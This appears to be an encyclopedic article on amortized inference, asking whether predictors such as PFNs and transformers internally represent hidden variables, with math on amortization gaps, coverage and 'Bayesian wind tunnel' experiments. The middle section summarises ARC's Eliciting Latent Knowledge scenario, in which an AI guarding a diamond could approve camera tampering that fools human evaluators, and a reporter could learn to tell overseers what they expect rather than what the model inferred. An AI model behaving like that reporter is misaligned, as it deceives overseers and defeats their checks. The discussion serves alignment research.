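# Does amortized inference leave explicit knowledge inside a predictor?

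## Amortized inference, predictors and hidden facts

Amortized inference is a technique in statistics and machine learning for drawing conclusions about things that nobody can observe directly. A researcher trains one neural network on many similar inference problems. The network then answers each new problem in a single pass from input to output, without the long probability calculation the problem would otherwise require. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a large purchase over the years of its use. Amortized inference similarly does most of the computation during training, so each later answer takes little.

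Some networks of this sort output a conclusion about the hidden fact itself, such as how biased a coin is. Others output only a forecast of the next observation, such as the chance that the coin lands heads. The forecast may be excellent even though the data depend on a fact the network never received, but this does not show that anything inside the network represents that fact. Researchers disagree about whether something usually does. The answer matters to AI safety researchers who want models to report what they have worked out about events that no human can check.

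### Latent variables and exact inference

A latent variable is a quantity that helps generate the data but does not appear in them. For example, a coin's bias affects every toss, but an observer sees only the tosses. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of objects moving on different planets. The laws of motion are the same on every planet but the strength of gravity differs, so someone on a new planet has to work out that one number from watching a few objects fall.

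Bayes' rule settles what the observer should conclude. Let z be the latent variable and c the observations so far. The observer starts with a prior p(z), which gives a probability to each value z might have before any data come in. The posterior is the distribution over z once the observations are in:

p(z | c) = p(c | z) p(z) / p(c)

The term p(c | z) is the probability of those observations if z had that value, and p(c) is the sum of p(c | z) p(z) over every value of z. Often the observer cares less about z than about what comes next. The posterior predictive is the distribution over a new outcome y:

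p(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | c) dz

Here x is the information the observer already has about the new case, such as the height from which the next object will drop. The formula averages the forecasts for each possible value of z, weighting each forecast by the posterior probability of that value.

Exact inference means computing these distributions without approximation. For a coin, this takes one line of arithmetic. For a model with thousands of latent variables that affect one another, the sum in the denominator can include more combinations than any computer could evaluate, so statisticians approximate. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, such as the popular No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), draw a long series of samples from the posterior. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues,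 2025), which argues for amortized methods, describes the samplers as accurate but sometimes very slow and points out that the simple families limit how exact a variational answer can be. Both approaches repeat the whole computation for each new dataset.

### Paying for inference in advance

Amortization removes that repetition. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, proposed to "invest computation upfront to support rapid online inference", and Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that the brain does something similar. They called ordinary algorithms memoryless because these do as much work the second time they process a question as the first. People do not seem to reason like that. In one experiment, 146 subjects judged which officers in a military hierarchy would defect to the enemy, given that an officer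 defects with probability 0.7 if the superior defects and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. Half the subjects answered a simple question before a harder one that contained it, and a subject's answer to the simple question helped to predict the answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). It did not help for the other half, who answered the questions in the opposite order.

As Gershman and Goodman interpret it, those subjects stored a conclusion about one officer and reused it. A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead hold whatever the problems have in common. The weights stay fixed after training and contain no conclusion about an earlier coin or planet that the network could look up.

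Amortization can make inference much faster. Müller and colleagues cite speedups of more than 200 times over earlier methods for Bayesian prediction on small datasets, and more than 10,000 times for extrapolating learning curves. Amortization also reduces accuracy somewhat, partly because one shared network sets every approximate posterior instead of a separate optimization fitting each one. The loss from this sharing is called the amortization gap.

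### Inference networks and predictors

An inference network, or encoder, outputs a distribution over the latent variable z, usually written q(z | x), where x is all the data the network receives. To train one, a researcher draws a value of z from the prior, simulates data from it, and adjusts the network to give that value more probability, then repeats the process with new values many thousands of times. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) applies the method to graphs, using one network to compress a dataset to a fixed-length summary and another to turn the summary into samples from an approximate posterior. Most such networks serve a single statistical model or a narrow family. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, built one that takes a description of the model along with the observations and returns a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, using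 much less computation per problem than NUTS.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), a widely used generative model, also contains an inference network, called the encoder. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) explains that the encoder maps each observation to the parameters of an approximate posterior over a latent variable z, and a decoder maps values of z back to data. Training uses no true values of z, so the model learns whatever code lets the decoder reconstruct the data. That code may or may not correspond to a fact that a person would recognize.

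A predictor outputs only p(y | x, c). The clearest examples are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). A PFN is a transformer trained entirely on synthetic datasets. For each dataset, a program draws latent variables from a prior, generates the data from them, and holds back one outcome, which the network is trained to predict from the rest. TabPFN, the best-known PFN, makes predictions about tables of data. The latent variable behind each training table is an entire causal graph, with noise and an activation function at each node. The program discards the graph after generating the table, and the network never receives it as an input or a target. Müller and colleagues report that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN still did better in 5 seconds than any rival method did after four hours of tuning.

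They also write that PFNs approximate the posterior predictive "without instantiating a posterior over latents", and they consider it a drawback that PFNs "hide the latent from the user". This is plainly right about the output, but it is less clear what it implies for the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes an input. Mittal and colleagues class PFNs with language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They remark that in such models it is hard to tell which activations carry information about the dataset and which belong to the particular prediction.

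Designers can build systems that output both the parameters and predictions of future data. *ALINE* (2025) trains its network on either target, and *Amortized Variational Inference for Joint Posterior and Predictive Distributions* (2026) fits a separate approximation to each. The hidden fact is explicit in those systems because their designers included an output for it, which a PFN doesn't have.

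### What cross-entropy training fixes

Researchers train predictors with a penalty called cross-entropy. The network states a distribution q over outcomes, the real outcome y arrives, and the penalty is −log q(y | x, c), which is small if the network gave y a high probability. Hold x and c fixed and average over the outcomes that could follow. Two lines then show where training leads:

E[−log q(y | x, c)] = H(p(· | x, c)) + KL(p(· | x, c) ‖ q(· | x, c))

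KL ≥ 0, with equality only if q(y | x, c) = p(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | c) dz

H is the entropy of the true distribution, the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and it does not depend on the network. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q lies from p. Training can lower only the KL term, which is zero exactly when q is the posterior predictive. So the best possible output for a network trained only on outcomes, never on values of z, is the correct Bayesian average.

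The proof in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the posterior predictive exactly, and it covers only datasets with positive density under the prior. A real network also does not reach the optimum. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) separates the error due to amortization from the error that even exact Bayesian prediction would make because a finite dataset leaves z uncertain.

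A more important limit for hidden facts is that the theorem constrains a network's answers but not how the network computes them. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) states the same theorem and describes it as "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it defines the best function but not whether a given network can represent or learn it. The formula integrates over z, so z does not appear in the result. A network could weigh up values of z one by one or use a shortcut that yields the same numbers, and its loss would be identical.

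### One toss, ten tosses

A coin illustrates the difference. Suppose every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After h heads in n tosses, the posterior over the bias is a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on that interval, with parameters h + 1 and n − h + 1. Its mean, (h + 1)/(n + 2), is also the probability that the next toss lands heads. Suppose one record has a single toss that came up heads, and another has ten tosses with seven heads.

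| Record | Posterior over the bias | Standard deviation | Heads next | Two heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 toss | Beta(2, 1) | 0.24 | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | Beta(8, 4) | 0.13 | 2/3 | 0.46 |

The two records lead to the same forecast for the next toss but different forecasts for the next two. The probability of two heads is the average of the squared bias, which equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance of the bias. The mean is the same for both records, but the variance is larger after one toss because the coin may still be one that lands heads almost every time, and such coins produce runs of heads.

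A network that only has to predict the next toss can store just the number 2/3, and it may treat the two records as the same. To predict the probability of two heads in a row, it also needs something such as the variance or the number of tosses. To predict runs of every length, it must distinguish any two records that lead to different posteriors, because the probabilities of one head, two heads, three heads and so on together determine the whole posterior.

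However, a network can distinguish posteriors without containing them. It could count heads and tosses, for example 7 heads in 10 tosses, add one to the first count and two to the second, divide, and get every next-toss forecast right without representing a curve over biases. One could reply that the pair of counts is the posterior in compact notation, since anyone with the Beta formula can convert one into the other. Much of the disagreement about larger networks is likewise about whether storing enough information to compute a posterior counts as representing it.

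A network that forecasts one toss at a time still needs more than the estimate of 2/3 if it has to go on forecasting. If the next toss is heads, the right forecast for the toss after it is 3/4 on the short record and 9/13, or about 0.69, on the long one. A network that carried forward only its last estimate would get at least one of them wrong. A transformer, though, has access to the whole sequence at every step and can recount the tosses, so it does not have to hold after ten tosses what it will need after eleven.

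In an old probability puzzle with the same numbers, an urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. After h reds in n draws, the chance of red is (h + 1)/(n + 2), and every sequence of colors has the same probability as the corresponding sequence of coin tosses. The urn has no hidden bias fixed at the start, although one can be defined afterwards as the long-run share of reds. A network trained on records from the urn and one trained on records from the coin therefore have the same data distribution and the same optimum. If one network comes to contain a posterior over a bias, the other could too, and nobody can tell from the data alone whether such a bias is a real feature of the process.

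### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a case where the hidden fact is the one that people care about. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating many locks, traps and other devices. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches through possible sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a human evaluator.

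Some sequence of actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, so that the evaluator sees a diamond in the footage and approves. If the predictor forecasts this footage correctly, Christiano and colleagues find it natural to conclude that it "knows" about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have forecast so well what the camera would show afterwards. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about such facts, which its overseers cannot check for themselves.

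The obvious approach is to attach a reporter to the predictor. This is an extra output head that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers. But two different kinds of reporter would score equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the predictor inferred, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach by watching the predicted footage. They agree wherever the person is right. In the case of the picture in front of the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse, because training rewards a human simulator for reproducing them.

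To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the footage, computes a joint distribution over all the others, and outputs the part about the rest of the footage. Under this assumption, the tampering "must be reflected somehow in the inferred joint distribution", and the direct translator's job is to map the predictor's variables to the ones that humans use. For instance, if the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator can find the diamond by searching those variables.

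The same assumption appears in the report's more detailed versions. One appendix models the predictor as a VAE with a latent vector z, and the reporter reads z directly. Another replaces the vault with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, where humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks. The predictor there is a program that does exact inference. It starts from a prior over histories of the grid, discards those that conflict with the observations and rescales the rest. In both appendices, the predictor represents the hidden fact because the example is designed that way.

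Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayes net is a simplification. They expect a real model to mix heuristics, correlations and other methods they cannot foresee, though they think it "pretty likely" that something like inference in a Bayes net will be among them. ARC's later post, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, calls the Bayes net "just one test case" and mentions others, including deduction from premises that a neural network generates. The simplification is fair for their purpose. They want a training strategy that works on every predictor, so they can reject a strategy if even one conceivable predictor defeats it, however unlikely that predictor may be.

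The assumption cannot support the opposite kind of claim, that some actual predictor contains a conclusion about the diamond for a reporter to translate, because that depends on how the predictor computes its forecasts. If a thief makes the camera play a recording on a loop, the footage from then on depends on the recording and no longer on the diamond. Training that scores a predictor on footage alone rewards it for representing the loop, but gives it little reward for tracking the diamond unless the diamond's location will affect the picture again later. Good forecasts are therefore stronger evidence that the predictor has an internal record of the tampering than that it has one of the theft. Even for the tampering, this is an argument about what a good predictor would probably do, and only measurements on trained networks can confirm it.

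### Probes, patching and the dispute

One of the two basic tools for such measurements is the probe, a small model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For the coin, a researcher would run the network on many sequences of tosses, save the activations from some layer, and train a probe to predict the variance of the exact posterior. If the probe predicts the variance accurately on sequences it did not train on, the variance is decodable from that layer.

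In patching, a researcher replaces some of the activations from one run with those from another and measures how the output changes. Swapping activations between the record of one toss and the record of ten should leave the forecast for the next toss at 2/3 whether or not the swap transferred any information, so the researcher has to measure the forecast for two heads in a row. If that forecast moves from 0.46 toward 0.50, the network uses the information in the patched activations.

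A quantity can be decodable without the network using it. The tosses are in the input, so the early layers contain a lot of recoverable information that no later layer uses. The output can also depend on a quantity that the network encodes in too tangled a form for a simple probe to read. And a network might encode the number of tosses one way for short sequences and another way for long ones, so that a probe fitted to the short ones fails on the long ones. A quantity is shared if the network encodes it the same way across inputs. ELK depends heavily on sharing, because people can train a reporter only on cases they understand, and its answers in other cases can be trusted only if the predictor encodes the diamond the same way there.

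Christiano and colleagues offer an informal test for knowledge. They look for a feature of the computation that is robustly correlated with the fact, where the correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss. The first condition resembles decodability, and the second resembles use. They do not claim a formal definition, and they leave hard cases to human judgment.

Four views compete over what such measurements should find.

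- On one view, good prediction requires an internal posterior, because a network that forecasts well over many possible futures must keep track of everything about the hidden fact that bears on them.
- Others hold that a predictor can skip the hidden fact, going straight from observations to forecasts and keeping only what its training scores.
- A third position is that explicitness depends on the reader, since the activations may determine the hidden fact and yet leave one reader a trivial calculation and another a hopeless one.
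- The last view is that hidden variables must be made explicit by design, through an architecture or a training target with a place for them, because prediction alone gives no guarantee that they will appear in a usable form.

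## How far trained networks depart from exact inference

If a network's answers differ widely from those of Bayes' rule, the network either does not compute the posterior or does not use it properly. Researchers have measured this error in most detail for inference networks, because they can directly compare these networks' output with the true posterior.

### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

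Variational methods score an approximate posterior q(z | x) with a quantity that does not require the true one. This is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), written L[q], where the average runs over values of z drawn from q:

L[q] = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)]

log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

The ELBO therefore never exceeds log p(x), and it falls short by exactly the divergence between the approximate posterior and the true one.

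Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this shortfall in two. An encoder can output only distributions from some family, such as Gaussians. Let q* be the member of that family that fits best for one particular x, found by a separate optimization for that x. Then:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains because no distribution in the family matches the posterior. The second is the amortization gap, the loss from sharing one encoder across all inputs.

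Suppose that z has the prior N(0, 1) and that x is one noisy measurement of it, drawn from N(z, 1). The posterior is then N(x/2, 1/2). Suppose also that an encoder outputs a Gaussian with the correct variance but a mean that is too high by 0.3. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, which here is 0.3² / (2 × 1/2) = 0.09 nats. The approximation gap is zero because the true posterior is a Gaussian that the encoder could have output, so the whole 0.09 nats is amortization gap.

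A model with two latent variables shows the other kind of error. Let z₁ and z₂ have independent N(0, 1) priors, and let x be their sum plus noise, again of variance 1. Given x, a high z₁ makes a low z₂ more likely, so the two are correlated in the posterior. An encoder that treats them as independent, as the usual VAE encoder does, loses ½ log(4/3), or about 0.14 nats, on every input, and more training can't remove this loss.

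The amortization gap usually varies from input to input. Suppose the encoder in the first example is a small network whose output mean cannot rise above 1.2. The encoder is exact for measurements up to 2.4. At x = 3 its mean is too low by 0.3, which gives a gap of 0.09 nats, and at x = 5 its mean is too low by 1.3, which gives a gap of 1.69 nats. But the model produces a measurement above 5 only about twice in 10,000 draws, so errors there add little to the average training loss.

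### Measured gaps

Cremer and colleagues trained VAEs on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10, with the colors reduced to three bits per pixel). To find q*, they optimized a separate distribution for each image, instead of using the encoder's output, until the ELBO stopped improving. They estimated log p(x) by sampling. They also compared a simple family of distributions, in which the latent dimensions are independent Gaussians, with a flexible one that passes a Gaussian through a series of learned transformations. The gaps are in nats per training image.

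| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Simple | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Simple | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Objects | Simple | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Objects | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the digits, the approximation and amortization gaps are about equal, but on the hardest images most of the error comes from amortization. The flexible family nearly closes the approximation gap on those images, yet the total error falls only from 52 to 44 nats.

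A larger encoder cut the amortization gap on the clothing training images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but Cremer and colleagues found that larger encoders overfit and did worse on images held out of training. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) instead recommends restricting the encoder's capacity so that neither the encoder nor the decoder overfits.

The approximation gaps in the table are also small because training adjusts the decoder along with the encoder, and the decoder moves toward models whose posteriors the encoder's family can express. The best simple distribution falls 1.43 nats short of log p(x) for the digit model trained with the simple family, but 24.6 nats short for the one trained with the flexible family. So the "true posterior" of a VAE depends partly on the approximation used to train it, and a close match to it does not mean that z corresponds to anything outside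 the model.

Later work has reduced the amortization gap without optimizing separately for each input. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* adds a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each observation. In its most controlled test, the researchers defined the data-generating process, with two latent variables and three observed ones, and fixed the decoder to match it. The average ELBO rose from −7.83 to −6.36. The decoder and output family did not change, so the gain of 1.47 nats is a reduction in the amortization gap. The posterior density at the encoder's mean rose from 0.53 to 0.84 of its peak value. But the original encoder had only two hidden units, and an ordinary encoder with 116 parameters did about as well as the adaptive one with 68.

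### What a decoder can correct

A VAE has two distributions over its latent variable z given an input x. The encoder outputs one, and the prior and decoder together define the other, the posterior, which is proportional to p(z) p(x | z). Where the two differ, the posterior is correct under the model, and anyone with the decoder can approximate it.

In the Gaussian example with x = 1, the encoder outputs a mean of 0.8 when it should be 0.5. The slope of the ELBO with respect to the mean m is x − 2m, which is −0.6 at m = 0.8. Moving the mean by a quarter of the slope gives 0.65, and a second step gives 0.575, so each step halves the error. The calculation uses only the prior and the likelihood. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes such methods, in which the encoder supplies a starting point and an iterative procedure refines it. Refinement removes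 the amortization gap but leaves the approximation gap, because the answer stays within the encoder's family of distributions.

Importance sampling can remove both. Ko and Domke draw many values of z from their network's Gaussian and weight each by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the density the network gave it, so values that the network made too likely count for less. On 12 real datasets, with up to 500 million draws each, the corrected answers were closer to a long reference run of NUTS than any rival method's, and they took about 2 to 10 seconds per dataset. The correction works only if the network puts enough draws where the posterior has its mass. On problems with more latent variables than the network was trained on, the correction improved the means but made the covariances worse.

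A pure predictor has nothing comparable. Mittal and colleagues point out that systems with a fixed likelihood can use its gradients to infer the parameters, whereas PFNs and language models that learn from examples in a prompt do not expose parameters for a task. If TabPFN misjudges a table, it has no internal p(x | z) that a user can check the answer against. One workaround is to give TabPFN a table of simulated cases in which the latent variable is the column to predict. Ko and Domke tested a method of this sort, and its error in the posterior mean was 0.130 with 10,000 simulated cases, compared with 0.053 for their own network. The workaround also needs a simulator that already contains the latent variable, so it shows what TabPFN can learn from labeled examples but not what it had inferred without them.

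A user can also estimate the posterior by simulating future data with the predictor. For the coin that landed heads once, the user could sample a toss from the forecast, add it to the record, get a new forecast, and repeat this for thousands of tosses. If the forecasts are exact, the final share of heads is a random draw from Beta(2, 1), and the shares from many such runs approximate the whole posterior. But this method relies on the same forecasts whose accuracy is in doubt, and it works only if they are consistent with one another.

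### Overconfidence and unfamiliar data

The average error can hide a more practical problem, which is that a network may misstate its uncertainty. Researchers usually check for this by measuring coverage. They simulate many datasets, use the network to compute a range for each that should contain the latent variable 90% of the time, and count how often it does. If the ranges contain the variable less than 90% of the time, the network is overconfident.

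In *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021), Hermans and colleagues found that every type of algorithm they benchmarked could produce overconfident posteriors. Scientists use simulation-based inference when they can run a model forward but cannot write down its likelihood, and they rely on the posteriors to rule out values of physical constants. For this purpose, a posterior that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because it can exclude the true value.

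More recently, Ko and Domke trained a network on datasets with up to 256 observations. Its 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time on problems like those in training, 91% in a test with up to 400 observations, and 57% with up to 1,024. Exact posteriors get narrower as data accumulate, so an error in the mean that was harmless at 200 observations can put the true value outside the interval at 1,000. Users can't detect this from the network's output, because the intervals look as precise as one would expect from so much data.

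The network fails here under shifted inputs because it had not learned to handle datasets of that size. The model is correct, and an exact method would have given the right answer. Importance sampling can correct the network's answers. When only the number of observations exceeded the training range, the corrected answers were on average closer to the reference than those of ordinary NUTS runs.

A misspecified simulator causes a different failure, which also affects exact inference. If the simulator's noise in the Gaussian example has a standard deviation of 1 while the real instrument's is 3, then with many measurements the exact posterior under the simulator is about three times too narrow, and its 90% intervals contain the truth only about 42% of the time. Better amortization does not help, because the network already gives the correct posterior under the simulator's incorrect noise level.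 A network trained on simulations may also receive real data unlike anything the simulator produces, in which case amortization error and misspecification error occur together.

A posterior over hidden facts found inside a network would therefore be the posterior under its training distribution. Someone who decodes it from familiar inputs and relies on it for unfamiliar ones risks the same drop from 87.5% to 57%, probably without noticing.

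### Are the forecasts consistent with any posterior?

Language models are harder to test because nobody knows their prior, so there is no exact answer to compare with. A weaker test is still possible, using what probability theorists call the martingale property. Whatever the prior, an observer who averages over a posterior for a fixed bias should expect no change in the forecast on average. In the coin example, the forecast of heads after one head in one toss is 2/3. It will rise to 3/4 if the next toss is heads and fall to 1/2 if it is tails. Weighting these by their current probabilities gives 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is the current forecast.

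Suppose instead that a network forecasts a 2/3 chance of heads now, but would forecast 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails. Weighted by the current forecast, the two later forecasts average 0.7, not 2/3. No prior over a fixed bias produces these numbers, so the network is not averaging over a posterior for a fixed bias.

Falck, Wang and Holmes applied tests of this sort to language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). They found that the models violated the martingale property and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more examples as a posterior's should. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

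That conclusion is sound for exact averaging over a fixed hidden quantity, but it leaves open two weaker possibilities. The forecasts 0.8 and 0.5 would be consistent for a coin whose bias drifts upward, and a model could plausibly learn from ordinary text that the order of a sequence matters. A network might also represent something close to a posterior and distort it slightly on the way to the output. Passing the test would also prove little. A network that always forecasts 2/3 would pass, because its forecasts match those of an observer who was certain of the bias from the start.

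### Bayesian wind tunnels

The strongest evidence of accurate inference comes from small networks trained on artificial problems with known answers. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* calls these problems "Bayesian wind tunnels". Every training sequence comes from a newly drawn problem, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing old ones.

One task uses bijections, rules that match each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network sees some pairs and must predict the output for a new input. The correct forecast gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the entropy of this forecast to within 0.003 bits on average. Its KL divergence from the correct forecast was under 0.01 nats, so the individual probabilities were also close to correct. The network does not have to represent a distribution over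 the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible bijections, because a list of the outputs already used is enough, much as a count of heads and tosses is enough for the coin.

The other main task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. Here there are five states and five symbols. At the start of each sequence the network receives the transition probabilities T and the emission probabilities E, so the only hidden fact is the current state. The exact posterior over it comes from a rule called the forward algorithm:

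α_t(s) ∝ E(o_t | s) Σ_s′ T(s | s′) α_{t−1}(s′)

The sum applies one random transition to the old posterior, and the factor in front reweights the result by the probability of the new symbol o_t given each state. On 20-step sequences, the length used in training, the transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits.

The meaning of this result depends on the training target, which the paper describes in two ways. In one passage, the network predicts the next symbol, but in the description of the experiment it predicts the posterior over the hidden state. The reported numbers fit only the posterior. Suppose a process has two states, stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and emits red with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. Starting from even odds, two reds in a row give A a probability of 0.92, and this distribution over states has an entropy of 0.40 bits. The forecast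 for the next symbol is 70% red, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The paper scores the network against the entropy over states, so a network that output correct forecasts of symbols could not have come within a ten-thousandth of a bit.

The network learned to output the posterior because that was its training target, so in this task it is an inference network. The experiment shows that a small transformer can carry out the forward algorithm very accurately, but it doesn't show that training on symbols alone would have led it to do so.

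A small entropy error doesn't guarantee accurate inference, because two distributions can have the same entropy and favor different states. The paper also reports a KL divergence of around 10⁻⁴ nats for this task, but the total variation distance given with it exceeds the maximum that divergence allows (√(KL/2), about 0.7%), so at least one of the two figures is wrong. A second transformer of almost the same size, trained for a comparison between architectures, had an entropy error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the first. That is still small against the maximum entropy of 2.3 bits for five states, but the first transformer's extreme precision evidently depends on the details of training.

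The comparison included Mamba and the LSTM, which process a sequence step by step with a fixed-size memory, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no memory or attention. A third task tested whether a network could look up one of 64 stored pairs.

| Architecture | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Lookup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
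| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

All of these networks have the same theoretical optimum on a given task, so the differences come from what each could learn. The LSTM could maintain a growing list of used outputs, but not a set of beliefs that changes at every step according to probabilities given in the input. The MLP's failure is harder to interpret because, according to one passage, it received the whole preceding sequence at once, and according to another, it processed each position on its own. If the second is right, training could not have fixed the failure.

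The transformer kept much of its accuracy on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50, with no jump at the training length. A version trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. Only the full transformer had learned a procedure that carried over to longer sequences, but tests within the training range would not have revealed how different the two versions were, because both were very accurate there. The researchers also shuffled the labels of the hidden states, which did not change the error. This result adds little, since a shuffled problem is just another draw from the training distribution.

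*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* also examines the activations. In the bijection network, removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold. Attention keys are the vectors that determine which earlier positions a later one draws on, and the keys for different inputs were closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be. Late in training, the attention outputs fell along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior. The paper interprets this as a representation of uncertainty. In this task, however, the entropy depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so the curve is also ordered by position, and a network that merely counted the pairs could produce it.

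This confusion doesn't arise with the hidden Markov networks, because the entropy in their task depends on which symbols appeared. Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each state. A linear probe for entropy explained 40% of the variance in that layer, compared with 0.4% in the LSTM. This fits other work on the geometry of belief states, but these networks were trained to output the posterior, so they had to form it somewhere.

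### Inferring the kind of rule

The follow-up *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026) comes closer to the case of a pure predictor. It adds a second hidden fact, the class of rule that generated the data. A program chooses with equal probability between two classes of rule on 16 elements. One class contains every bijection, and the other contains only rotations, which add the same constant to every number and wrap around at 16. The network trains on outputs alone and never receives the class as an input or a target.

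Suppose that the first two pairs fit a rotation. Once the first pair has fixed the constant, a rotation makes the second output certain, while an arbitrary bijection could have given any of 15 unused outputs. The odds are therefore 15 to 1 for a rotation. A third matching pair multiplies them by 14, which makes the probability of a rotation 0.995. The correct forecast gives the output that the rotation predicts a probability of

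P(rotation) + (1 − P(rotation)) / (16 − k)

after k pairs, and the other unused outputs share the rest. Dalal and colleagues solved this equation backwards to turn the network's forecast into an implied probability for the class. With ordinary numbers as inputs, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an average error of 0.12 bits in entropy and 0.04 in the implied probability. A version with 152 million parameters cut the entropy error to 0.005 bits.

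This network was never taught the hidden class, yet its forecasts behave almost exactly as though it had weighed the two classes by Bayes' rule. But the implied class probability is calculated algebraically from the network's output. Dalal and colleagues leave probing the activations for the class to future work, so a network that reached the right forecast without representing the class would score just as well.

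They also found problems on which the same training failed. When they replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and supplied a key at the start, the entropy error was 1.28 bits. It was still 1.17 bits with 316 million parameters, and training a 25-million-parameter version for more than three times as long did not help. The network could learn each part separately. A model trained only to translate symbols with the key was 100% accurate, but one that had to translate and then add reached only 18.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 6.25%. If the symbols kept the same meanings throughout training, the entropy error was only 0.009 bits.

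The network predicted accurately with changing symbols when the rule needed no arithmetic. An involution is a rule that undoes itself, so if 3 goes to 9 then 9 goes to 3, and a network can check this by looking up an earlier pair. The error on involutions was 0.009 bits with changing symbols and 0.011 with numbers. The network did not learn rules of the form ax + b even with ordinary numbers, with an error of 1.11 bits at 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 at 25 million. Dalal and colleagues did not try these rules with their longer training runs or the gradual curriculum that had sped up learning on rotations, so the rules may still be learnable.

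In every one of these tasks, the exact Bayesian forecast minimizes cross-entropy. Whether training produces that forecast seems to depend on the calculation the evidence requires. A network can infer one hidden fact almost perfectly while missing another that looks only slightly harder. So anyone who argues that a predictor must have inferred a fact because its training rewarded doing so also needs evidence that the network can make that inference.

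Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task to five commercial language models from 2024 and 2025. The models' uncertainty fell as evidence accumulated, but their entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest entropy error but the largest error in the implied class probability, 0.50, so a smaller entropy error does not imply a more accurate class probability. GPT-4o had the smallest error in class probability, 0.18.

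These figures mix several sources of error. The researchers had to estimate the forecasts from the five most likely continuations or from 20 samples. The prompt also said only that the rule was a bijection, not that half of the rules were involutions. A model that gave involutions a low prior probability would correctly require more evidence before favoring one, but the comparison would count this as an error. GPT-4o's direct forecasts picked the correct output 21.4% of the time, but its accuracy was 9.0%, close to chance, when it was prompted to reason step by step. Its written reasoning correctly stated that the output must be one not yet used but did not mention the involution, although its direct forecasts gave the correct output a probability of 98.7% where the evidence was strong.

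## The view that good prediction requires an internal posterior

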